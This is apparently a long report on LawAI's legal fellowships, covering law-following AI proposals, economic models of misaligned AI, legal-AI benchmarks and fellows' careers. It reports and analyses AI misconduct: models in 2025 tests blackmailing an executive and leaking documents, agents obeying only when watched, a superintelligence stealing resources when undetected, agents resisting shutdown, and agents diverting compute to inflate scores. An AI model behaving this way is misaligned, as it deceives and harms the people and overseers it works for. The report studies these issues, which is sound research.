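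Their case is strongest for agents that work for governments. A police officer who receives an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent that simply does what its user intends has neither reason to refuse. Immunity makes lawsuits a weak deterrent here, and a president can pardon people who commit federal crimes. If agents replaced much of the civil service, a leader who wanted to break the law would need far fewer people to cooperate. *Law-Following AI* therefore recommends requiring anyone who wants to use an agent in a high-stakes setting such as government to show first that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the same case for a wider audience, and Winter recommended law-following AI to a committee of the European Parliament in July 2025.

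Developers could instead give agents moral principles that users can't override. One argument for using the law is that legislatures have democratic authority to make it, whereas a company has no such authority to write a moral code. The law is also written down in recognised sources, is usually more precise than morality, and has courts to settle disagreements about it.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines had programmers translate a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes and cases directly, so O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that agents follow a broad set of laws. They consider central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law essential. They don't want perfect obedience to every law, so an agent could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal. The law would also have to treat the agents themselves as "legal actors", which have duties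 but not necessarily any rights.

### What critics said at the 2025 workshop

LawAI invited more than 40 scholars to Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without attributing a common view to the participants. Its 32 authors include three people who have held LawAI fellowships: Julius Hattingh, Henry Thompson and Anat Lior.

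Much of the law is ambiguous. An agent may have to choose between a statute's literal words and its purpose, or decide whether a precaution is "reasonable". It could predict what a court would decide and consult a human lawyer in hard cases, although consulting one every time would make it much less useful. These approaches work fairly well for an ordinary business dispute, where there are many past cases. They work less well for a new kind of government order that no court has considered, which is the kind the authors most want agents to refuse.

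Other participants worried about enforcing the law too consistently. Many people who support speed limits would object to a car that never let them speed, and legislators may have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally. The proceedings conclude that agents probably shouldn't obey perfectly, at least for many laws. Focusing on serious crimes and constitutional rights answers most of this objection, because few people want those laws enforced only occasionally.

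The proceedings contain little discussion of the serious problem of unjust laws. The argument from democratic authority doesn't apply in a dictatorship, where an agent that reliably followed the law might report dissidents because a statute required it. A developer could add moral limits, but the developer would then again be choosing which laws deserve obedience.

Participants discussed differences between countries' laws mainly as a limit on tests of legal ability. But these differences also complicate obeying the law, because an agent in Ireland may work for a customer in Texas and send messages to India, and something legal in one place may be a crime in another. O'Keefe addressed a version of this problem in an earlier discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, replying to a critic that the proposal required only "some defined set" of human rules, not all laws. That makes the task manageable,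 but somebody still has to define the set. This is relatively easy for a government's own agents, since the set can start with that government's constitution and criminal code.

Some critics thought that treating agents as legal actors would distract from the companies that build them. Others thought it didn't go far enough, because a court can't fairly decide whether an agent broke the law unless someone can defend it. The authors accept the second point and expect that agents would need some rights, though many fewer than people have. Courts would also need a way to judge an agent's intentions, since many crimes require intent. Most participants preferred to infer an AI system's intentions from whatever best explains its behaviour, without asking whether it has experiences.

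### Do current AI agents obey the law?

Most tests of legal AI measure what a model knows. On LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. In one experiment on negligence, models, like human jurors, gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Legal scholars mostly think cost and effectiveness should matter more, so agreement with jurors isn't clearly a success.

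An agent can know the law and still break it. In 2025 Anthropic tested models as agents in simulated companies, where some blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that the models sometimes acknowledged the relevant rule in their written reasoning before choosing to violate it. They had only ordinary business goals, so their misconduct didn't come from a dispute about values. Hernandez Delgado concludes that training agents to follow the law would be no more reliable than training them toward any other target, and that an agent might obey only when it expects to be watched.

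This is a stronger objection than the ambiguity of the law, because blackmail is plainly illegal. It makes the proposed demonstration before deployment much harder to trust. A good test would have to offer the agent a real advantage from breaking the law and convince it that nobody was watching. The objection doesn't refute the case for requiring law-following agents in government, since a rule can forbid agents that fail.

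Eugene Kim tested compliance with the Fair Housing Act as an ERA fellow in 2025. His test is closer to what the proposal needs than a law school exam is, but it covers only one statute, and an agent that complies with it may still break other laws, for example by stealing data. The attack on Hugging Face provided real-world evidence, since a law-following agent should have refused to take part.

### Treaty-following AI

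Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the idea to treaties in a December 2025 article. A treaty-following agent would refuse to take actions that violate a particular treaty, even if its own government ordered them. LawAI says that states could deploy such agents to make their promises more credible, and that the agents could carry out a treaty's terms without waiting for officials to do so.

For example, two rival states might agree not to attack each other's power grids and require all their military cyber agents to obey the agreement. Neither state would have to detect every planned attack if it could trust the other's agents to refuse to carry them out. A post in O'Keefe's older series, also called *Law-Following AI*, discusses the danger that lawless agents would undermine agreements meant to keep the peace.

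The plan replaces one verification problem with another. Each state would have to confirm that its rival's agents follow the treaty, that nobody has altered them since the inspection, and that no other agents are secretly doing the forbidden work. Few governments would let a rival examine their military software so closely. Treaty-following AI therefore seems more promising for agreements where states already accept inspections, or where they mainly want to avoid accidental breaches.

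Treaties can also be harder to interpret than domestic law. The workshop examined the law of war, under which an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues note that lawyers have struggled to turn this comparison into a formula. An agent that interpreted the rule too loosely would kill civilians, and one that interpreted it too strictly might fail to protect soldiers who relied on the agent. Many states have declared that military AI must comply with the law of war, although that law mostly regulates how armies use weapons, not how engineers design them.

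### Thompson's model of misaligned agents

Law-following and treaty-following AI both require developers to control what their agents are disposed to do. In his fellowship project on budgets and government sanctions, the economist Henry Thompson considers what happens if developers fail to do this. A limited budget restrains an agent whatever its goals, because the agent can buy less of anything that becomes more expensive.

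Thompson (2025) develops the argument about sanctions in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson thanks O'Keefe for comments but credits the Institute for Humane Studies for support, so the paper may not be the fellowship project itself. Thompson assumes a superintelligent AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and aims to maximize the number of paperclips. The system needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can punish it, for example by cutting off its electricity or computing power.

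Suppose the system gains 100 from unpunished theft and 60 from trade, but loses 40 if people punish it for stealing. People lose 50 if they tolerate the theft and 20 if they punish the thief and recover the zinc, so they will punish theft. The system predicts this and trades, since gaining 60 is better than losing 40. But if people would lose 70 by punishing theft, they will tolerate it, and the system will steal.

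In this version, people always know about the theft and who did it. The result changes if the agent can hide its crimes. If people catch it with probability *p* and the other numbers stay the same, the system can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 40*p* from stealing. This exceeds the 60 it gets from trade whenever *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but no penalty deters an agent that is certain to escape detection. Thompson's system is in effect one of O'Keefe's henchmen, because it obeys the law only when it expects to gain more by obeying.

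Thompson then removes the government's power to punish and considers three harder situations.

| Situation | What people can still do | What the AI does if it is patient enough | What it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several equally strong AI systems | Move production to a rival's area | Takes a share each year | Steals everything, and people leave |
| One dominant AI system | Produce less after a theft | Takes a share each year, like a tax | Steals everything, then whatever people still produce |
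| An AI system with only one chance to take anything | Produce only what they need themselves | Pays in advance for more | Ignores them |

Patience is how much the system values future income. Suppose it can take 100 this year and only 10 in each later year, or 40 every year. It will choose the steady 40 if it values income a year away at two-thirds or more of the same income today. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. In Thompson's model, short-sighted systems steal more, so Thompson warns about proposals to make AI systems safer by having them care only about the near future.

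According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the system and it gives little weight to the future. But avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. A patient system with only one chance to take anything pays for its zinc even though nobody can punish it, but a dominant system that takes a share each year is still stealing. Thompson accepts that such a system might enslave people and keep them healthy because they produce more that way.

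The more serious weakness is the assumption that the system needs what people make. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence would gain by leaving simple work to people and using its own computing power for harder tasks. This holds only while people produce more than the system could get from the land and energy that keep them alive. If it could build robots that made more zinc with the same resources, it would lose nothing by taking everything, however patient it was. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient system and suggests that people could pay it not to harm them, but they would need to have something it wanted and couldn't take.

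Punishment also has to matter to the agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that legal penalties will work well on AI systems, which don't necessarily have human interests. An agent designed to value its own money might put that money before its user's interests, and one designed to value its freedom might resist being shut down. Thompson would answer that almost any goal requires resources, so taking them away will hurt any agent. That is plausible for a system with a lasting goal, such as making paperclips, but less so for an agent whose only goal is a high score on its present task and that can finish before anyone reacts.

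*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a later economic model with a less hopeful result for agents of that kind. In the model, agents divert a company's computing capacity from useful work to raising their scores, and the more they divert, the more likely a loss across the whole economy becomes. Because the loss would affect companies' income more than the agents' scores, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents relative to raising their scores as the loss becomes more likely. These agents are largely protected from the damage, unlike Thompson's dominant system, which holds back because it would share in it.

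*Institutional AI* (2026) is closer to Thompson's view and proposes outside rules that make misconduct unprofitable, whatever agents want. LawAI's summary of Thompson's project goes further and calls technical and institutional alignment "substitutes", meaning that better institutions could make up for worse training. That can be true when a government can catch and punish the agents. An agent that can evade detection and punishment may still trade when trade is profitable, but only a law-following design would stop it from stealing when theft is more profitable.

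## What skills do fellows learn, and how?

LawAI's fellows learn mostly by working on a project and finding its flaws. In its 2027 calls for applications, LawAI offers a mentor, talks by experts and help with career planning, but lists no compulsory course or exam. In LawAI's annual report, a US fellow from 2025 describes being "thrown into the deep end, in the best way possible".

### Working under a mentor

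The mentor probably matters most in the first two weeks, because a fellow who starts with too broad a question can lose half of the ten weeks to it. The fellows' week together is the second week of every summer 2027 track. In 2025 the guests included Max Katz, a policy adviser to the US Senate. A fellow can ask someone like Katz which version of a question a legislator would want answered, and still have time to change the question. Few fellows have results by then, so criticism of the work itself has to come later, from the mentor, team meetings, presentations and other fellows' comments on drafts.

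LawAI offers technical workshops to EU Law fellows, while the other two calls for applications don't mention any. It invites Legal Frontiers fellows to its 2027 workshop on law-following AI. The Legal Frontiers team also welcomes methods from outside ordinary legal research, such as economics, history and the statistical study of how law works in practice.

Fellows at the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) also taught one another. According to LPP, in 2021 they organised weekly discussion groups on subjects from AI to space governance, and ran sessions with staff on research methods and software.

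A fellow who writes one long paper practises developing a full argument and leaves with a publication or at least a draft. But ten weeks is short for a law review article, and a fellow whose main idea fails in week six may have little else to show. Fellows who help with several staff projects learn to answer other people's questions, sometimes for a government or a company. The resulting work may stay private or list many authors, as does the report on emergency hiring that Alexandra Jumper helped write. The long paper probably suits a future academic better, because law faculties hire largely on publications. Someone who hopes to work for a regulator would learn more from the shorter projects.

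How fellows get their topics also affects what they learn. LPP's early fellows mostly proposed their own, and one was surprised by how much freedom they had. LPP then planned to have fellows choose from a list of topics that would be more useful to decision-makers. Fellows who propose their own topics have to judge which questions are worth answering, a step they can largely skip when they work from a list.

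LawAI's current approach falls between the two. US fellows decide on a topic with their mentor, and EU Law fellows can pick an existing project or develop their own. The US track dropped "Research" from its name for 2027, and LawAI tells fellows on that track that they may get to help advise officials.

### One question from start to finish

LawAI's US team, for example, wants to know how to measure computing power in ways that developers can't easily evade. In April 2025 its staff sent comments on definitions to the state advisory group whose report preceded California's SB 53. A fellow who joined this work might start by asking whether developers can escape SB 53. That question is far too broad, because a company could split a model's training among several firms, misreport how much computing power it used or move abroad, and each raises different legal issues.

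With the mentor's help, the fellow narrows the question to one case. A company generates text with an older model that is too small for SB 53 to cover, which takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations. It then trains a new model, partly on that text, with another 7 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it covers the new model only if both amounts count. If the new model is covered, the company must publish a report on it at release and tell the state about serious incidents.

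The fellow now looks for authorities, the statutes and cases that a court would rely on. Under SB 53, the total includes computing for the "original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The statute doesn't mention generating data, but in *Hassan v. Mercy American River Hospital* (2003), California's supreme court explained that the word "includes" ordinarily enlarges a definition instead of limiting it. The fellow also looks outside California for comparisons. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts computing used to generate artificial data, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 expressly covered some models trained on another model's output.

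The legal materials don't explain how developers make such data, so the fellow has to ask an engineer. Generating each piece of text takes roughly two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. A model with 1 trillion parameters that writes 20 trillion pieces uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Companies often discard much of this text because it is poor. If this company kept a quarter of it, and only that quarter counted, the total would be 8 × 10²⁵ operations and SB 53 wouldn't apply. A lawyer who had never asked about discarded text would probably leave it out of the analysis.

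At first, the narrow reading, which excludes generating data, looks clearly better. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, and the company made the data before that process began. The steps that the statute adds to the training run all come after it. Legislators in Brussels and New York who wanted broader rules wrote them into their texts.

The fellow then has to build the best case for the opposite reading. The word "include" suggests that the list is incomplete. SB 53 also counts computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. That presumably covers the computing used to write the attempts, and it would be odd to exclude the same computing because the company did it a week earlier and saved the results in a file. The question is no longer easy, but the narrow reading is still somewhat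 more likely to win because it fits the ordinary technical meaning of "training run".

### The same answer as an article, a memo and a clause

A law review article on this question might run to 20,000 words. The fellow would need a thesis that goes beyond one sentence of a Californian statute, which the legislature might amend before the article appeared. The thesis could be, for example, that laws should count all the computing that contributes to a model's abilities, wherever it takes place. The article could also cover the history of compute thresholds, a comparison with Europe, and serious objections, such as that a developer who buys data can't easily find out how much computing the seller used.

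A two-page memo for a legislator's staff would leave out nearly all of this and begin with the answer:

> California's AI transparency law probably does not count computing used to generate training data, though a court could disagree. A developer could therefore keep a powerful model outside the law by moving work from training into data generation. The legislature can close this gap with a short amendment. The Department of Technology can recommend one in its annual review of the law's definitions, but cannot make the change itself.

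The memo might mention *Hassan* in half a line. It should also separate legal doubt from factual doubt. Nobody knows what a court would decide, but an amendment would make that irrelevant. It is also unclear how many developers generate enough data to matter, and the legislator's staff can ask companies about that before working on a bill.

The amendment is the shortest text and in some ways the hardest to write. A first attempt might be:

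> The quantity of computing power shall also include computing used to generate data on which the model was trained.

Another fellow commenting on this draft could find several mistakes. It leaves out discarded text, because the model was never trained on it. It also makes developers count computing by strangers whose AI-written pages ended up on the web. And if a company spent 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on a dataset that it used for many models, even the smallest of them would fall under the law. A second attempt might be:

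> The quantity of computing power shall also include computing that the developer used, or paid another person to use, to generate data for training the model, whether or not the developer kept the data. This paragraph applies only if the original training run used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The last sentence protects small models but creates a new gap for a developer that keeps its training run just below 10²⁵. The fellow could mention this difficulty briefly in the article and omit it from the memo, but has to choose a number when drafting the clause.

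### The skills, and who wants them

The Californian question requires five skills. Doctrinal research means finding and interpreting the law that governs a question, and law schools already teach it well. They give much less practice in drafting statutes, which requires thinking about how a hostile reader would use each word. The fellow also needs enough technical knowledge to define terms. For this question, the fellow had to learn what happens to discarded text, but not how to train a model. Writing for officials partly means leaving things out. Stating uncertainty means telling the reader how likely the answer is to be wrong and what could change it.

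Employers want different mixes of these skills. LawAI's one-year Research Scholars need most of them because they both write papers and answer outside requests. Doctrinal research is just as useful to Loevy + Loevy's AI Fellow, who takes AI companies to court, but a summer of policy work gives no practice in questioning witnesses. Legal writing also differs between the two kinds of work, since lawyers argue for one side in a court brief but should admit doubt in a memo.

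In-house lawyers at AI companies usually negotiate contracts and advise on products close to release, and a fellowship teaches neither skill. In-house jobs are a substantial part of the profession. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that 29.0% of privately employed US lawyers worked outside the legal services industry in 2024, barely up from 28.7% in 2019, and finds no clear shift towards in-house work since ChatGPT appeared.

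### Which skills still matter when AI does the research

AI can now do a good deal of doctrinal research. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law, with tools for searching the web and case law. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed what a correct answer had to contain. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and its citations were valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned about 85% of the available marks. Without the search tools it passed on only 8.7%, so it depended heavily on finding and reading the law.

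Newer models do better. By 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon gave passing answers to 55.8% of questions, according to the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored 55.3%, and each question took it about five minutes and cost about 59 cents. A fellow has good reason to use a model at that price, but nearly half the answers will lack something essential or contain a bad citation, and they may look just as convincing as the rest.

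The leaderboard has no score for humans, so these scores don't show that the models are worse than lawyers. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall and practising lawyers averaged 69%, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types.

The models do worse on the kind of question a fellow works on. Drozdov and colleagues found that they passed 20.4% of questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. The SB 53 question requires this, and it also has no agreed answer. The benchmark leaves out questions without agreed answers because nobody could mark them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that widely used legal benchmarks give models questions that someone has already prepared as a lawyer would. A high score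 on them is therefore little evidence that a model could turn "can developers escape SB 53?" into a case worth analysing.

Complete legal documents are harder still. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 tasks from 24 practice areas, and a document gets no credit if it contains a seriously misleading falsehood. The leader is a version of Astra for Law, a legal research product that OpenAI launched in September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). It met 94.4% of the individual requirements but fully passed only 20.8% of the tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the requirements, 96.0%, but averaged 1.68 serious falsehoods per task, against 0.03 for Astra for Law. A supervisor who checked only whether the document covered every point would prefer Muse Spark and miss the falsehoods that opening the sources would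 reveal.

Four University of Minnesota professors tested whether junior lawyers still learn when AI does part of the work, in a randomised trial of about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the trial in detail. The students had 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five sources, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them then answered six questions without AI or notes, and spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to revise their work on the client's problem with AI.

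The students who used AI from the start wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the client's problem, which everyone worked on without AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, thinks AI had helped them understand the law. But the students could consult their earlier summaries during this task, so they may instead have done better because they had better notes. The six questions are a better test of understanding, and early use of AI did no measurable harm to students' performance on them.

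Revising with AI often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse. This should worry fellows more than the summaries, because asking AI to polish a finished memo seems harmless. In the SB 53 memo, for example, AI might cut the word "probably" to make the first sentence smoother.

Fellows may also need instruction in using AI tools. PulseAugur's *GenAI training boosts legal analysis productivity* reports an experiment with 164 law students in which those given AI without training wrote shorter answers with more errors, and a brief training session reversed this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut students' working time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Highlighting directs readers to the original text, where a fellow working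 on SB 53 would notice the word "include".

Together, the trials support using AI early to find and organise authorities, then reading them and writing the argument without it. At the end, AI is better used to look for a missing case or a stronger opposing argument than to rewrite the text. Schwarcz argues in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that legal training helps people use AI well because it teaches them to ask follow-up questions and challenge answers. If that is right, testing the opposing interpretation becomes more valuable as AI makes the first interpretation easier to produce.

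But students in a trial lasting a few hours had already learned to research without AI. In *If AI does the junior work*, Ng (2026) asks what happens when AI takes over the tasks law firms have used to train junior lawyers, a question no short experiment can answer. The Minnesota professors also warn that new lawyers may never learn to keep working on a hard question if they always delegate it.

LawAI's 2027 calls don't set out how fellows may use AI in their research. Legal Futures' *The AI competence test every junior solicitor should pass* (2026) proposes asking junior lawyers to explain an argument that AI helped them produce. Fellows already present their work to colleagues, who can interrupt to check their understanding in the same way. A mentor could also have each fellow research one question by hand before seeing the AI's answer. A law firm would struggle to bill a client for that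 time, but a fellow's stipend covers it.

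## Where do former fellows work?

Most of the former LawAI fellows whose careers are public have gone to universities or think tanks. LawAI reports that the European AI Office has hired five of its alumni, but four had been Research Scholars, a salaried one-year post, and only one had been a summer fellow. It also says that alumni work at leading AI companies, but does not name them.

### Twelve careers

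Of 19 people who held a seasonal fellowship at LawAI or the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) between 2020 and 2026, 12 have a later job, fellowship or degree on public record.

| Fellow | Fellowship | Before | Just after | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu | 2020 | Unknown | Research affiliate, LPP | Doctoral student, University of Cambridge |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | 2020 or 2021 | Probably a law student at Yale | Clerk to a federal judge | Fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, which he has left |
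| Colin Bradley | 2021 | Graduate study in law and philosophy | Clerk to a federal judge; academic fellow at New York University | Assistant professor of law, University of Southern California |
| Matthijs Maas | 2021 | Research on AI governance | Senior Research Fellow, LPP | Senior Research Fellow, LawAI |
| Amal Sethi | 2021 | Unknown | University of Hamburg | University of Hamburg, in June 2022 |
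| José Jaime Villalobos | 2021 | Study of international law | Research staff, LPP | Multilateral Governance Lead, Future of Life Institute |
| Alexandra Jumper | US, 2025 | State Department lawyer | Research Scholar, LawAI | The same |
| Madalina Nicolai | EU Law | Policy work in Brussels; fellow at another think tank | Research Scholar, LawAI | The same |
| Henry Thompson | Legal Frontiers | Doctorate in economics | Assistant professor of economics, University of Mississippi | The same |
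| Julius Hattingh | Legal Frontiers, 2025 | Lawyer in New Zealand; master's degree at Yale | Doctorate at Yale, due to begin in 2025 | The same |
| Anat Lior | Winter | Assistant professor of law, Drexel University | The same | The same |
| Prakriti Bandhan | EU Law, winter | Master's degree at Cambridge | ERA fellow | ERA fellow, summer 2026 |

The 12 are not a random sample. LawAI chose Jumper, Nicolai and Thompson as "featured alumni" for its annual report, and LPP chose most of the early fellows to show what its programme had led to. Professors and think tank researchers are also easier to trace, because they nearly always have public biographies, while company lawyers and junior officials often have none. The table therefore probably overstates how many fellows go into academia and think tanks.

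Six of the 12 former fellows had their latest known position at a university, two of them as doctoral students. Another five were at think tanks or advocacy groups, counting Phillips-Robins's former job at Carnegie, and Bandhan had moved to another fellowship. These shares don't describe fellows in general, because the table leaves out many of them. It includes only six of the 21 fellows LPP had in its first two summers.

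Three of the other seven, Jennifer Lee, Thomas Dorsey and William Dinneen, were still law students when LawAI wrote their profiles. The remaining four come from the first two cohorts. Legal Priorities Project records show that Lisa Forsberg became a research affiliate and that Piotr Bystranowski planned a paper with its researchers, but neither role was necessarily a job. Daniel Bertram's chapter on climate change and Marta Kartawik's study of economic regulation don't show where they went next.

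Some people's job titles make them look like former fellows. John Bliss spent a year at LPP in 2022 as a "Senior Research Fellow", but the CV *John Bliss* (Bliss, 2026) lists a post at the University of Denver's law school since 2018. Bliss later sat on a Colorado Senate task force on AI while still a professor. Kevin Frazier, the first AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas, was also a Senior Research Fellow at LawAI, which is a staff title. Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program* says Frazier had previously been an assistant professor elsewhere. Counting either as a fellowship success would credit a short programme for an established academic career.

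### Think tanks and advocacy groups

A think tank job is the most natural next step, because the work is nearly the same. The Legal Priorities Project reports that it hired four people in 2022, two of whom, Maas and Villalobos, had been fellows the summer before. Employers learn things about a researcher during a two-month fellowship that they would not learn from an interview.

Villalobos began his fellowship by studying how groups make decisions about existential risk. He then turned to whether lawsuits could reduce that risk, and continued this project as an employee, according to LawAI's *José Jaime Villalobos*. The project produced an internal report. He has since moved to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, where his job is to help build a new international system for governing AI, according to the institute's *José Jaime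 Villalobos*. He still has a research affiliation with LawAI and another with a governance centre at Oxford.

Moving from a think tank to an advocacy group changes the work, even when the job titles are similar. Someone hired to promote a treaty has less freedom than a think tank researcher to conclude that the treaty is a bad idea, although Villalobos had already argued for one while he was affiliated with LawAI.

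Jumper and Nicolai became Research Scholars at LawAI. LawAI's 2025 annual report lists them among its 11 Research Scholars and Senior Research Scholars, and others on the list may also have been fellows.

Nicolai's career shows that this path can involve several temporary posts. She worked in Brussels for a public affairs consultancy and then a semiconductor manufacturer, and also spent two years on brand protection and intellectual property enforcement. She entered AI policy through a winter fellowship at another think tank, where she studied how developers should report tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Including the LawAI seasonal fellowship and the Research Scholar post, she has held three fixed-term positions in the field. A lawyer with a mortgage or young children may find the temporary contracts harder to accept than the pay.

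Phillips-Robins joined the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that studies international affairs, after two years in government. Think tanks value former officials because they know how a department reaches decisions and whom to call, which a seasonal fellow straight from law school doesn't know.

### How governments hire lawyers

Governments employ lawyers as legal counsel and as policy advisers. If the US Department of Commerce wants to restrict exports of a new AI chip, its counsel advises whether the statute allows this and how to write the rule so that courts uphold it. A policy adviser recommends which chips to cover and which countries to exempt. Fellows do some of both kinds of work, but the two jobs have different entry requirements.

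Counsel in a US agency must have a law degree and belong to a state bar. Agencies can hire lawyers under Schedule A, without the normal competitive process. Several departments recruit new graduates and judges' clerks through special programmes, while others look for people with a few years in practice. According to LawAI's *Alexandra Jumper*, Jumper had been a clerk and a law firm associate when she joined the State Department. Her fellowship came after that government job.

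A policy adviser doesn't have to be a lawyer. Advisers who work closely with a cabinet secretary are usually political appointees and leave when the administration does. Agencies mostly fill permanent policy posts by advertising them and ranking the applicants, and a fellow can compete for these jobs with a short memo or a published analysis. Contacts matter a good deal for political appointments, which is one reason to spend the summer in Washington.

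Agencies cannot borrow seasonal fellows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, because it requires people to have been in their job for 90 days and a ten-week fellowship lasts only about 70.

### The Department of Commerce

In its 2027 call for US fellows, LawAI says previous summer fellows have gone on to law and policy roles at the Department of Commerce. At least one of them, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, was a senior policy adviser to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, from 2023 to 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*. He covered subjects including AI, semiconductors and export controls.

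His fellowship came two or three years earlier, when AI was only one of LPP's subjects. Some LPP documents date it to 2020 and others to 2021. His project asked how American democracy could represent the interests of future generations. It inspired a paper on how federal agencies should analyse catastrophic risks, which won first prize in LPP's 2022 writing competition. Judges from outside LPP assessed the entries without seeing entrants' names. He then clerked for a federal appeals judge before going to Commerce.

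The paper is plausibly connected to the job, since both concern how the executive branch deals with large risks. But his Yale law degree, appeals court clerkship and earlier work as an editor at *Foreign Affairs* would also have made him a strong candidate.

Jennifer Lee also worked at Commerce, but before her fellowship. According to LawAI's *Jennifer Lee*, she served in the Biden White House and then worked on policy and strategic planning at Commerce under Raimondo. She later went to Harvard Law School and became a LawAI summer fellow. So only one of the two fellows whose pages mention Commerce went to work there after the fellowship.

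There may be few such jobs. LawAI puts the budget of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, at roughly $10 million a year. Most of that has to pay for technical work. Lawyers have more openings in the parts of Commerce that write and enforce export controls, where knowledge of AI is useful but trade law is the main subject.

### The European AI Office

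Two former Research Scholars started at the European AI Office in 2025. When LawAI wrote its annual report, two more had accepted offers to join in 2026, and a former summer fellow was also due to start there that year. LawAI didn't name any of the five or describe their jobs, so an outsider can't check whether the three due in 2026 started.

Research Scholars have clear advantages over summer fellows here. They spend a full year on work that can be close to the AI Office's own. Nicolai, for example, studies general-purpose models and systemic risk. The four scholars may also have started with more experience. Some may have held a seasonal fellowship before becoming scholars, so LawAI's two categories may overlap.

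The timing probably helped, because the Commission was about to start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models and would need people who could write decisions that stand up in the EU's courts. A separate Legal Service gives the Commission formal advice and represents it in court, so the AI Office's lawyers are not quite counsel in the American sense. They work in a policy department and may spend much of the week with engineers.

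The Commission fills many specialist posts with fixed-term contract agents, who normally need citizenship of an EU country and a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. LawAI's EU Law track has neither requirement, so some of its fellows can't easily join the Commission to help enforce the rules they have learned about. They can still advise companies on those rules or study them at a university.

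### The UK AI Security Institute

LawAI's claim that it has alumni at the UK's AI Security Institute is harder to confirm, because none of the 19 fellows has a public record of working there. LawAI's annual report calls the body the "UK AI Safety Institute", its name until early 2025, while the 2027 call for Legal Frontiers fellows uses the current name.

The claim may still be true. The institute is part of a government department, and most civil servants have no page on its website. LawAI would also be taking a pointless risk by inventing an alumnus at an organisation whose staff it meets regularly. But applicants can't tell from the claim how many fellows went there, or whether they went as lawyers.

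A policy role would be an easier way into the institute than a legal one. Most lawyers who advise British ministries work for the Government Legal Department, which recruits qualified solicitors and barristers and places them with a ministry. The institute can hire its own policy and research staff, who don't need to be qualified lawyers. A seasonal fellow with an LLM but no right to practise in England could apply for those jobs.

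LawAI's broadest claim, on its "about" page, is that alumni of its programmes have gone on to "senior roles" in the US government, the AI Office, the UK institute, AI companies and elsewhere. Phillips-Robins's job at Commerce fits that description. Most of the others in the table are earlier in their careers, as assistant professors, doctoral students or one-year scholars. "Programmes" could also include the Summer Institute, a conference lasting a few days, and attending it is a much weaker connection to LawAI than spending ten weeks on a paper.

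### AI companies

No named former fellow has a confirmed job at an AI company. The claim that alumni work at leading companies comes from LawAI, which makes it in general terms in its annual report and calls for applications. Cullen O'Keefe, LawAI's director of research, previously led a policy team at OpenAI, but he helped to found LawAI and was never one of its seasonal fellows.

The statement also doesn't specify what kind of jobs these alumni have. Companies hiring counsel usually want a qualified lawyer with several years' experience at a law firm or in another company's legal department. A student who gives up a summer at a law firm for a fellowship may take longer to get that experience.

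Policy teams at AI companies follow legislation, answer government consultations and talk to officials. They tend to recruit from governments, legislative offices and think tanks, so a fellow who has written for officials has relevant work to show. The people who make sure a company obeys laws such as California's SB 53 do both legal and policy work. They have to know what the statute requires and what the engineers measured. Nicolai's research on system cards would be good preparation for that job.

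Companies don't publish biographies of most of their staff, so these teams could include several former fellows. LawAI could clear this up without naming anyone by publishing how many alumni are at AI companies and whether they work as counsel, in policy or in research.

### How to become a law professor in the United States

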